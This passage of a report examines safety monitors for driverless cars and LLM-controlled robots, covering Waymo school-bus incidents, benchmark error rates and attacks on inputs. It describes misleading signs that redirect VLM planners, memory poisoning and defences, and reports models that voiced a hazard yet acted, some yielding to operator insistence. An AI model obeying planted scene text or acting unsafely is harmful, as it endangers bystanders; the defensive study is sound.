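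The incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

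The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Opening an inquiry does not establish that the update failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

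### Which check could have caught it?

A check on speed and clearance would probably have passed these manoeuvres. In the first known case, the car slowed to 5 miles per hour before continuing. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding collisions worked normally throughout.

Input validation would not have helped with the original fault either. The car had recognised the bus and was already yielding to it, and the mistake came from a prediction about whether the bus was in the way.

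A monitor could have caught these plans with a rule about what the bus's signals mean, such as "once stopped for a school bus, stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in". It would have needed only information the car already had. The recall report does not mention Waymo's layer for checking plans against traffic law, so it is unclear whether that layer missed these plans or did not yet cover them.

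The same rule might have failed on 12 January, because the monitor would have released the car if it had treated the assistant's answer as proof that the signals were off. The monitor also needed to check the evidence, for example by requiring camera images showing that the bus's stop arm was folded in, just as Certified Control requires lidar points showing that a lane is clear.

### The reply from advocates of hard limits

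Researchers fill these benchmarks with dangers that hard limits miss, so the results cannot show how common such dangers are. The 39.6% from HazardArena is the chance that a robot completes a harmful instruction once it has received one. If one household instruction in 10,000 were harmful in this way, the robot would cause harm about once in 25,000 instructions. If one in 100 were, it would cause harm about once in 250. The researchers did not measure that share, and Kim and colleagues' results on falling objects have the same limitation.

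They can also argue that most serious injuries come from collisions. Military flying offers some support, since Weber found that most F-16 pilot deaths come from crashes into the ground. For driverless cars and robots, supporting the argument requires separate injury counts for plans that broke a checkable limit and plans that did not. Neither the benchmarks nor the official records on the school-bus cases contain these counts. Those records also describe violations without collisions, so they are evidence of risk more than of harm.

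Even a complete count of collisions would not show how much harm happens within physical limits. If a car passes a stopped bus and a child runs out from behind it, the accident report will record a collision, although the mistake was to pass the bus. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Police said the student had entered the road away from the crossing, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary school*. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave in school zones, particularly at drop-off and pick-up times. A monitor can enforce a lower speed there, but it must first identify the school zone and detect that children are arriving.

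The strongest argument in the reply is that many semantic rules become bounds once written down. Tsai and Hariri's mission check uses only positions, zones and a fuel budget. The school-bus rule is an interlock that holds the car's speed at zero until a condition is met. A small program can enforce rules like these, and engineers can test it thoroughly.

The argument covers enforcement much better than recognition. Software still has to identify the bus and read its signals, and somebody has to think of the rule beforehand. Waymo's engineers had thought about school buses, but their rule about waiting for a bus conflicted with their rule about not blocking one. Two more recalls in 2026 involved other situations in which ordinary driving became dangerous. According to NHTSA, cars in one recall could enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed, and cars in the other could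 slow down and then drive into standing water.

Waymo temporarily addressed both problems by limiting where and when its cars could drive. It restricted motorway driving because of the construction zones, and it tightened its weather rules and updated its maps because of the flooding. Austin's school district had asked for a similar limit, according to an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office. The district wanted the cars off the road when children are commonly picked up and dropped off. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was on the road at 7:55 in the morning. Such a limit doesn't need software that can recognise a school bus, but it would suspend the service twice every school day.

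## How often are semantic checks wrong, and are they fast enough?

A semantic monitor usually needs a trained model to recognise a school bus, a toddler or a hot drink, and trained models make mistakes. The monitor also has to finish its check before the machine acts.

### How SafeGate decides

SafeGate checks the commands that people give a robot in plain language. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, use a language model to look for hazards and a fixed rule to make the decision:

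1. The language model receives the command, a description of the scene, any known facts about the user, and the robot's abilities. It looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the finished task would leave behind. It rates how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it, and lists missing facts.
2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template written by people. The templates draw on ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, and contain conditions that prevent the hazard.
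3. The fixed rule rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent. It defers to a person if a hazard has no template, a critical fact is missing, or the model is unsure about a serious hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command.
4. For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the conditions from the templates into a "contract". Some conditions must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and some stop the robot if they come true.
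5. A planner writes a plan, and a program works through it to check that it satisfies the contract. If repeated repairs don't fix a faulty plan, SafeGate rejects the command.
6. While the robot works, SafeGate checks the contract before and after each action. A violation halts the robot, and the planner can't override the halt.

If a parent asks the robot to take hot tea to the child on the sofa, the model should list scalding as a hazard and the child's age as a critical missing fact. SafeGate then prompts for the child's age. If the model doesn't list scalding, the fixed rule has no hazard to act on. RoboGuard depends on its language model in the same way.

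### Results on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested the first three steps on 230 written commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and most of the rest ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with SELP (which turns instructions into temporal logic) and with two language models given only a safety prompt.

| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
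| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |

SafeGate also ran on GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o alone comes from the structure around the model. Without that structure, GPT-4o deferred on nearly half of the safe commands. However, it was better at recognising ambiguity, deferring on 91% of the ambiguous commands compared with 28% for SafeGate.

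RoboGuard's 39% is far above the 2.3% that its developers measured under attack, but the tests were very different. The developers used seven harmful behaviours that RoboGuard's three general rules covered, and RoboGuard checked finished plans against a map. Obi and colleagues had it judge commands before any plan existed, and it had no option to defer.

In 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, RoboGuard allowed 28. Its rules failed when the danger came from missing information or from the state of the room after the task. For example, "bring the bottle to the person" breaks no rule, but the bottle might contain bleach. SafeGate blocked all 30, but because every scenario was hazardous, this test doesn't measure how often it blocks safe tasks.

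Obi and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the first set of hazard templates, so SafeGate may do worse on commands that others choose. RoboGuard did worse on both tests that other teams designed. The experiments on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

### What 100 trials without a miss can show

SafeGate missed none of 100 unsafe commands, but by the rule of three its true miss rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Suppose a home robot receives 100 commands a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe. It would receive an unsafe command every ten days and, at a 3% miss rate, accept one about every 11 months.

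Safety integrity levels give a rough standard for comparison. A level 1 safety function may fail on up to one demand in ten, so a 3% miss rate would be low enough. Level 2 requires a failure rate below 1%. Demonstrating that would take about 300 representative unsafe commands without a miss, and demonstrating level 3 would take about 3,000.

Even that comparison is too favorable to a language model, because its mistakes are more like software bugs than random hardware failures. A model that misses a hazard in one kitchen will probably miss it in similar kitchens, and every robot with the same model will share the error.

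### False alarms when hazards are rare

HazardArena's VLM judge caught 77% of unsafe scenes and blocked 10% of safe ones. Suppose a robot with that judge makes 100,000 plans, and one in 1,000 is unsafe. There are then 100 unsafe plans and 99,900 safe ones:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hazards caught} &= 0.77 \times 100 = 77\\
\text{hazards missed} &= 0.23 \times 100 = 23\\
\text{false alarms} &= 0.10 \times 99{,}900 = 9{,}990
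\end{aligned}$$

The judge raises about 130 false alarms for every hazard it catches. At 100 plans a day, the owner would see ten false alarms a day, and the robot would carry out an unsafe plan about once every six weeks. The judge's 23% miss rate is too high even for level 1.

The false alarm rate is also far above the targets for cars. NVIDIA's illustrative target was one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. A robot that has ten false alarms in each eight-hour day would have 12,500 in 10,000 hours. A household robot that pauses is much less dangerous than a car that brakes on a motorway, so more false alarms are acceptable, but probably not ten a day. To have no more false alarms than catches, the judge would have to block fewer than 0.08% of safe plans.

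The result depends heavily on how common hazards are. If one plan in ten were unsafe, the same judge would catch 7,700 hazards and raise 9,000 false alarms, which might be acceptable in a dangerous workplace. Benchmarks in which half the examples are unsafe understate how much false alarms would matter in most homes.

Chen and colleagues, who built HazardArena, also tested a smaller judge. When it received only the image, it flagged every scene, so its perfect catch rate doesn't show that it could tell unsafe scenes from safe ones.

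*RESCUE* (2026) examined whether acting on a monitor's alarms helps, using 1,562 runs of VLAs and 128,340 alternative continuations of those runs. Monitors with good detection scores could still do more harm than good once false alarms, timing, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening were taken into account.

### Tests with newer models

Several teams have tested models newer than GPT-4o. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, gave nine models 1,000 household actions, each with a written description of the room. Half of the actions were unsafe, such as wiping a stove burner that was still hot. The last two columns below apply the calculation for 100,000 plans to four of the models:

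| Model | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions blocked | Hazards missed out of 100 | False alarms in 99,900 safe plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 22.7% | 1 | 22,700 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 16.0% | 3 | 16,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 4 | 21,400 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% | 8 | 6,600 |

All four missed far fewer hazards than HazardArena's judge, but three of them blocked more safe actions. The test was easier in one respect, because the descriptions gave the relevant facts, such as the burner's temperature, which a real monitor would have to get from sensors.

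*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,992 complete plans, each with an image of the scene. GPT-5.5 judged 79.8% of them correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 judged 79.5%, but the two would behave very differently as monitors. Half of the plans were unsafe, and the published scores imply that GPT-5.5 caught about 68% of the unsafe plans and blocked 9% of the safe ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught about 86% and blocked 26%.

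PlanGuard, a much smaller model trained for this job, classified 87% of plans correctly. It caught about 87% of unsafe plans and blocked 13% of safe ones. Its training and test plans came from the same process, which probably raised its accuracy, although most of the test plans involved types of scene, hazard or planner that were absent from training.

PlanGuard was less accurate on plans in which each step looks harmless but the order is dangerous, such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside it. It judged 67 of 100 such test plans correctly, compared with about 50 for guessing. When it judged each step separately, it got 56 right.

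*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The models controlled a simulated robot arm themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about separate monitors. Each of the 11 tasks combined a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one task, the robot had to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space was a child's toy box.

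GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol acted unsafely in no more than 10% of runs, but they left 28% and 20% of the harmless tasks unfinished, respectively, when controlling the arm. The simulator or the arm's limited reach caused some of those failures. Claude Fable 5.2 finished more of the harmless tasks but acted unsafely in about a quarter of the hazardous runs. In nearly all of those unsafe runs, it first declined, then complied when the operator insisted.

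Across the six models Alt tested, the model's output mentioned the hazard before the action in 73% of the unsafe runs. This is a good reason to use a separate monitor that can stop the robot, because the controller often identified the hazard and still acted. It is also a reason to keep the operator's reassurances from the monitor, as RoboGuard does with the user's instructions. But in 32% of the unsafe runs with step-by-step control, the model's output did not mention the hazard, so a monitor based on the same model might miss it too.

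Models also have trouble judging physical details from video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell from recordings if a robot had succeeded at its task. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. On assembly tasks that depended on whether parts were touching, no model exceeded 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. These tests covered finished attempts, but a monitor needs the same ability to confirm that a robot is gripping a hot mug securely.

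The wording of an instruction can also change a semantic check's result. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.1 scored recordings of real robots against several wordings of the same instruction. It rated 15.3% of the 613 recordings as failures under one wording and successes under another.

### Response times

HazardArena's judge took about three seconds per query. In that time, the planner for the robot hand described by Gao and colleagues would send 30 new targets, and the hand's low-level controller would correct the joints 3,000 times.

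A monitor can take twice as long as a single query to respond to a hazard. Suppose each query takes three seconds and the monitor starts a new one as soon as the last one finishes. If a toddler walks into view just after the monitor takes an image, the toddler will first appear in the next image, three seconds later, and the answer will take another three seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel three metres before the monitor could stop it. Li and colleagues warn that the time spent diagnosing a problem may cause the collision the monitor should prevent.

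The delay matters less when the planner writes a list of steps. A robot about to spend five minutes tidying a room can wait a few seconds while a model checks the plan. SafeGate uses its language model to analyze hazards before the robot starts, then checks specific conditions during the task. Obi and colleagues do not report how long either stage takes. A VLA is harder to monitor this way because it produces new movements continuously.

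A smaller model can answer faster, but *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that models small and fast enough to run on a robot generally scored lower on physical safety. PlanGuard shows that training a small model for one job can make up for its size. PlanGuard also gives its verdict before its explanation, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the full answer.

Li and colleagues describe another learned monitor, RC-NF, that responds in under a tenth of a second. It learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when the robot or the objects move differently. It can detect a failed grasp, but it may miss a robot handing a knife to a child, because the motion may look like a successful handover.

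Another solution is to do the slow reasoning in advance. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, note that queries to a VLM can take several seconds. Their system, FORTRESS, asks a large model beforehand to list general dangers for the site, such as "near human" or "high temperature". A text-embedding model turns each danger into a list of numbers, $e_\phi$. When the robot later has to judge a location, the system describes what is nearby, converts the description into numbers $e$, and marks the location as unsafe if

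$$1 - \cos(e, e_\phi) < \Delta_\phi.$$

The left side is small when the description and the danger have similar meanings. The designers set the threshold $\Delta_\phi$ from descriptions of safe scenes, so that the left side would fall below it for only a chosen share of them, such as 5%. The check can distinguish a person standing on a ladder, which suggests a possible injury, from a person or a ladder alone.

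On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of the fast, embedding-based method caught 82% of unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones. Asking the reasoning model o4-mini about each description caught all the unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. The fast method's results depended heavily on the embedding model, and with a different one it caught only 51% of unsafe descriptions. An engineer would need data from the intended site to choose the embedding model well.

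The most accurate monitor may not give the most useful warnings. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open vision-language models on 34,912 recorded images from mobile robots. Qwen was best overall at classifying situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, but InternVL was better at warning early in several set-ups. The test used recordings, so no robot had to react to the warnings.

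### What European law requires

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. It covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but six high-risk categories need an outside assessor. These include self-evolving safety components and machines that contain them. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

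A passage quoted by IBF Solutions also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that can be foreseen, at the time of sale, from how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Under it, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the EU AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), this makes the Machinery Regulation the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

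Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A semantic monitor sold to stop a robot from scalding children seems to qualify. A system intended only for convenience or user assistance does not, so the provider's description of a product affects which rules apply. The Omnibus does not set a maximum rate of missed hazards or false alarms.

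The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. ASTM's F3269 standard requires a monitor to have the same level of assurance as the function it protects. Engineers can meet that requirement for a program that compares altitude with a terrain map, but they have no established way to meet it for a large VLM.

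## What happens when someone tampers with the inputs?

Independent sensors rarely fail at the same time by chance, but an attacker can target several of them at once. A monitor can still work during an attack if the attacker doesn't control the information the monitor uses. Researchers have studied attacks on four main targets: the sensor signals, the scene in front of the sensors, the text that the planner reads, and the safety controller itself.

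*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar machines and 61 studies of defences. Half of the attack studies involve sensors and perception, while three-quarters of the defence studies involve checks on the robot's actions. These figures measure what researchers have chosen to study, not how often anyone attacks a working robot.

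### False sensor signals

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. They traced how a false signal passes through a vehicle's software and what it can make the vehicle do:

| Target | Error in the software | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Wrong position | Wrong route, or leaving the road |
| Lidar | Phantom objects, missing objects or wrong position | Needless braking, a collision, or leaving the road |
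| Radar | Phantom or missing objects | Needless braking, a lane change or a collision |
| Motion sensors | False movement | Bad plans, sometimes a collision |
| Camera | Phantom objects or misread traffic lights | Unexpected manoeuvres or traffic violations |

Tampering with a sensor doesn't always cause an accident. An object missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image, and tracking software tolerates errors that last only a moment. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines several kinds of sensor. The other 55 might be much less effective on a real car, but there is little evidence of how well combined sensors resist them.

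Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, and an attacker falsifies its lidar data to hide a lorry 30 metres ahead. A bounds check that uses the lidar lets the car continue. If the attacker instead adds a lorry that isn't there, the same check makes the car brake unnecessarily, as the attacker intended.

A semantic check might detect the hidden lorry if it has its own camera image, but would miss it if given only a list of objects the car's software built from the lidar data. An input check has the best chance because it can compare the lidar with the radar or the camera. On a small robot whose only distance sensor is a lidar, all three checks may depend on the same false data.

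### Altered scenes

Someone can also alter the scene itself, even if the sensors measure it accurately. Zhang and colleagues describe altered signs, vehicles and road surfaces that make a car's software miss an object, misclassify it or put a lane in the wrong place. Possible outcomes include collisions, needless braking and leaving the road. Other drivers can also behave in ways that make the software's predictions wrong.

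Many input checks would miss the tampering, because the readings are still recent, within their normal range and from the right sensor. Comparing data from different kinds of sensor is more useful. For example, a camera-based network may fail to recognise an altered vehicle that still shows up as a solid object in the lidar data.

A bounds check can work well against tampering if it doesn't have to recognise anything. A rule against driving into solid objects applies even if the software fails to label the object. But a monitor that takes the speed limit from a road sign will enforce the wrong limit if it misreads the sign. In the review, a misread sign leads to a traffic violation only if the car has no map data to contradict it, so a stored map of speed limits would help.

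Semantic checks are the most vulnerable to tampering because they depend on recognising objects correctly. Using a different vision model from the planner's may help, but only testing can show how often both models are wrong about the same scene.

Zhang and colleagues also found practical obstacles to these attacks. Many of the attacks require detailed knowledge of the victim's software, and weather, lighting and movement make them less precise. In one study, keeping a car's predictions wrong for six frames in a row was much harder than making them wrong for one frame.

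Those obstacles may not protect every learned planner. The review covers vehicles with separate modules for perception, tracking, prediction and planning. It leaves out end-to-end driving and systems built on large general-purpose models. An end-to-end planner may have no separate tracking module to filter out a brief error. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a wider review of how machines withstand faults and attacks, calls reliable performance under attack a major research challenge for driverless cars.

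### Text that the planner reads

A planner built on a VLM can read signs, labels and screens. This is useful when a sign marks a closed road, but it also lets other people's text influence the plan. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) reported that misleading signs redirected VLM-driven machines in up to 95.5% of simulated tracking trials and at least 87% of trials on a real vehicle.

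A check for whether the image is genuine would pass it, because the sign really is there. The monitor would instead have to determine whether the machine should obey the sign.

A simple bounds check doesn't read text, so a sign can't influence it directly. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, built such a check for a robot whose language model could order it only to move, turn or stop. Before the robot moves a distance $d$, a program tests whether

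$$l(\theta) - d \ge d_{\min}$$

for every direction $\theta$ within a set angle of straight ahead. Here $l(\theta)$ is the lidar's distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction and $d_{\min}$ is the clearance that must remain. If the nearest obstacle is 2 metres away and the required clearance is 0.3 metres, the robot may move 1.5 metres but not 1.8.

The complete system improved results by 30.8% when attackers inserted misleading instructions. Besides the distance rule, the system gave the language model security instructions and a record of earlier commands, so the rule accounts for only part of that gain. The rule would not stop misleading text from sending the robot to the wrong room by a clear route. The language model and the distance rule both use the lidar scan, so a false scan could mislead both.

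A semantic check could notice the wrong room by comparing the plan with the user's request. But if the monitor is a VLM that looks at the same camera image as the planner, it reads the same sign. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model judge may repeat the planner's failure if the two share a model, prompt style or source of information.

Planners also receive text from stored memories, retrieved documents and other robots. If a robot saves false text in its memory, that text can affect many later tasks. Liu and colleagues found only two attack studies and two defence studies that covered memory or retrieved documents.

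### Triton and the safety controller

In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were part of a safety instrumented system, the kind that closes a reactor's feed valve when the pressure gets too high.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the attackers got in through the plant's other networks and gained complete remote control of the safety system. If the plant had then become dangerous, the system might not have shut it down. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment that alleges the malware was meant to make the system unsafe while it appeared to work normally. The U.S. government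 attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute and has charged an employee of the institute, but no court has tested the charges.

Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the malware. The Justice Department counts two emergency shutdowns. The controllers' self-checks worked, but malware without those bugs might not have triggered them.

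A bounds, semantic or input check running on a compromised controller gives no protection, because the attacker can change the limit, the test or the result. A separate monitor that watched only pressure and temperature would also have detected nothing at first, because the plant was running normally. A spring-loaded relief valve would still have opened at its set pressure because it contains no software. The Therac-25 accidents led to the same argument for hardware protection.

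The FBI's advice to operators includes the following:

- Keep safety systems on an isolated network, and use a one-way gateway to send their data elsewhere.
- Lock the controllers in cabinets and restrict physical access to them.
- Connect the engineers' workstations to the safety network only, and scan portable media before use.
- Display an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is set to allow reprogramming, and audit the keys regularly.

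The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advised operators to remove the key and store it securely. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a version released in June 2018. In 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and that attackers could design similar attacks on other manufacturers' safety systems. Isolation is harder for driverless cars and robots that receive software updates over the internet.

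### Independent sensors and physical consistency

Extra copies of a sensor protect well against random faults. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) point out in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that extra copies do not help against an attack designed for that type of sensor, because every copy has the same weakness. Using different types of sensor is a better defence, because the attacker has to make them all give consistent false readings.

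Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite benchmark results showing that combining sensors improves resistance to attacks on a single sensor. Attacks designed to target the combination can still bias the result. A car could also compare its readings with those of nearby vehicles, but only when some are in range, and it would have to trust the data they send.

Physical-consistency tests can reveal tampering as well as accidental faults. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a car's satellite position with data from sensors inside it. The researchers set the alarm threshold for single large deviations at the largest disagreement they had observed between the two sources. This threshold allows for ordinary sensor error, but it cannot reveal a false position that stays within that error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write that monitors that check the planner's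 output are similarly better at catching large or lasting deviations than subtle ones. They also note that consistency checks on perception work best outdoors, where there are more features to compare.

Tsai and colleagues used a broader test on a small research vehicle. Their monitor combines a mathematical model of the vehicle with machine learning to represent normal behaviour. If the vehicle's behaviour looks too abnormal, a verified backup module takes over, much as in Simplex. The monitor detected an attack that blinded the vehicle's depth camera. But if the model of normal behaviour is inaccurate, the monitor can miss attacks or raise many false alarms.

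### Signed data and software fingerprints

Signed sensor readings, as in Certified Control, reveal changes made after the data leaves the sensor, but not false signals fed to the sensor or changes to the scene itself. Signatures can also protect messages between a robot's components, as long as the keys stay secret. Liu and colleagues cite research on ROS 2, widely used software for connecting robot components, that found stored keys and configuration were still weak points even with the security features on. Their survey found six studies of attacks on networks, cloud services and the software that links components, but only two of defences.

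The perception software needs protection too. Tsai and colleagues' vehicle regularly calculates a cryptographic hash of this software, including the model's weights and configuration files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the files change, so comparing it with a trusted copy reveals tampering. In their tests, this check detected modified software.

The comparison shows only that the files have not changed since someone recorded the trusted hash. If an attacker corrupted the model during training, the trusted hash is that of the corrupted model, and the files will match it. This matters because 16 of the 58 attack studies in Liu and colleagues' survey involve training data, models or the supply chain.

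### Keeping untrusted text away from the checker

RoboGuard keeps the user's instructions away from the model that writes its safety rules. Liu and colleagues want to extend this idea to everything a robot reads. Each piece of information would carry a record of where it came from, how old it is, and what it may influence.

Under such a system, a sign in a corridor could warn the tea-carrying robot that the floor is wet but could not give it a new task. If another robot reported that the corridor was empty, the tea-carrying robot would need independent evidence before relying on the report.

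This restricts what untrusted text can do, but it doesn't make the remaining information true. Liu and colleagues note that even a perfectly built plan verifier gives false assurance if someone has forged the world state it checks.

A checker that ignores all text in the scene has a further problem, because some signs are genuine warnings.

### Telling genuine signs from false ones

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, developed a defence that tries to obey genuine signs and ignore misleading ones. It divides the work into three calls to a VLM:

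1. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the camera image.
2. A judge receives that list, the user's instruction and safety rules for the setting. It decides whether the text is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to change the task.
3. The planner follows the sign if the judge accepts it. Otherwise it ignores the sign and follows the user.

The researchers tested seven models on image-editing and household-robot tasks. They counted a model as following the text in an image if its plan was closer to that text than to the user's instruction. Their comparison with and without the defence includes these five models, all from 2025 or earlier:

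| Model | Misleading text followed, without defence | With defence | Helpful text followed, without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5's zero for misleading text doesn't show good security, because the model also ignored almost all the helpful text. Similarly, a filter that removed every instruction in the image blocked all the helpful text along with all the misleading text when used with GPT-4o.

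The defence depends on the judge. When the researchers gave Gemini only the observer, the share of misleading text it followed rose from 5.5% to 36%. Across both kinds of task, the full defence reduced that share to an average of 2.46%, and most models still followed more than 95% of the helpful text.

The researchers also tried the defence in a few realistic cases. Without it, a robot arm ignored a handwritten note about wet paint and planned to move the freshly painted toy. With it, the system warned the user instead. In edited street scenes, the defended system stopped for a "Road Closed" sign and ignored an irrelevant advertisement that had made the undefended system turn. These examples show how the defence is meant to work, but they are too few to give an error rate.

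Invisible changes to an image, calculated with full access to the model, were much harder to stop. They succeeded in 34 to 56% of cases with the defence and 85 to 94% without it. Compressing the image first worked better, reducing their success rate to between 3 and 8%. Chang and colleagues consider such attacks less feasible against robots than against image-editing software, because the attacker has to alter the whole digital image.

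A sign's text could also influence the judge, because it is copied into the judge's input. Chang and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to the defence, but argue that deceiving both the observer and the judge is harder than deceiving one model. The three calls run one after another, which may be too slow for driving.

### Attacks that make the monitor stop the machine

Some attackers may want only to stop the machine. Liu and colleagues describe published attacks that freeze a robot or repeatedly trigger its safety rules until it stops carrying out tasks. A bounds check can cause a stop by braking for a phantom obstacle, and a semantic check can cause one by treating every warning in the scene as genuine. An input check that halts the robot whenever two sensors disagree would let an attacker stop it by corrupting one of them.

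Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report false stops, delays and completed tasks alongside the share of attacks that a defence prevents.

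## What should the machine do once a plan is rejected?

Blocking a dangerous plan doesn't make a machine safe. It may still be moving at speed, carrying something hot or standing in traffic, and something has to control it next. Engineers choose among five main kinds of fallback:

| Fallback | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The machine can stop, and the place where it stops is safe. | An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. |
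| Preset manoeuvre | One manoeuvre suits every situation that triggers it. | The software misjudges the situation and starts the wrong manoeuvre. |
| Minimal correction | The plan is nearly right. | The goal is wrong, as when a filter merely slows an arm that is handing hot tea to a toddler. |
| Replanning | There is time to plan again, and the planner's information is correct. | The new plan relies on the same mistaken map as the old one. |
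| Asking a person | Somebody answers in time and knows enough to decide. | The person is distracted, busy or wrong. |

The F-16 uses a preset manoeuvre, Simplex switches to a verified backup controller, and SafeGate defers to a person when a critical fact is missing. Ganai and colleagues write that many replanning methods only repair part of a path. That doesn't help a drone whose landing site is on fire, because the drone needs a new destination.

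Advocates of hard limits prefer a fixed action that engineers can verify in advance, while advocates of semantic validation reply that the safest action depends on the scene. Three accidents and failures on public roads show what can go wrong with preset fallbacks.

### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

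| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 44 mph | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.6 seconds | 45 mph | The classification kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. |
| 1.5 seconds | 44 mph | The software planned to steer around an unknown object partly in the car's lane. |
| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. |
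| 0.2 seconds | 40 mph | An alarm sounded, and the software began a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 seconds | 39 mph | The operator took the wheel. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk across the car's path. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

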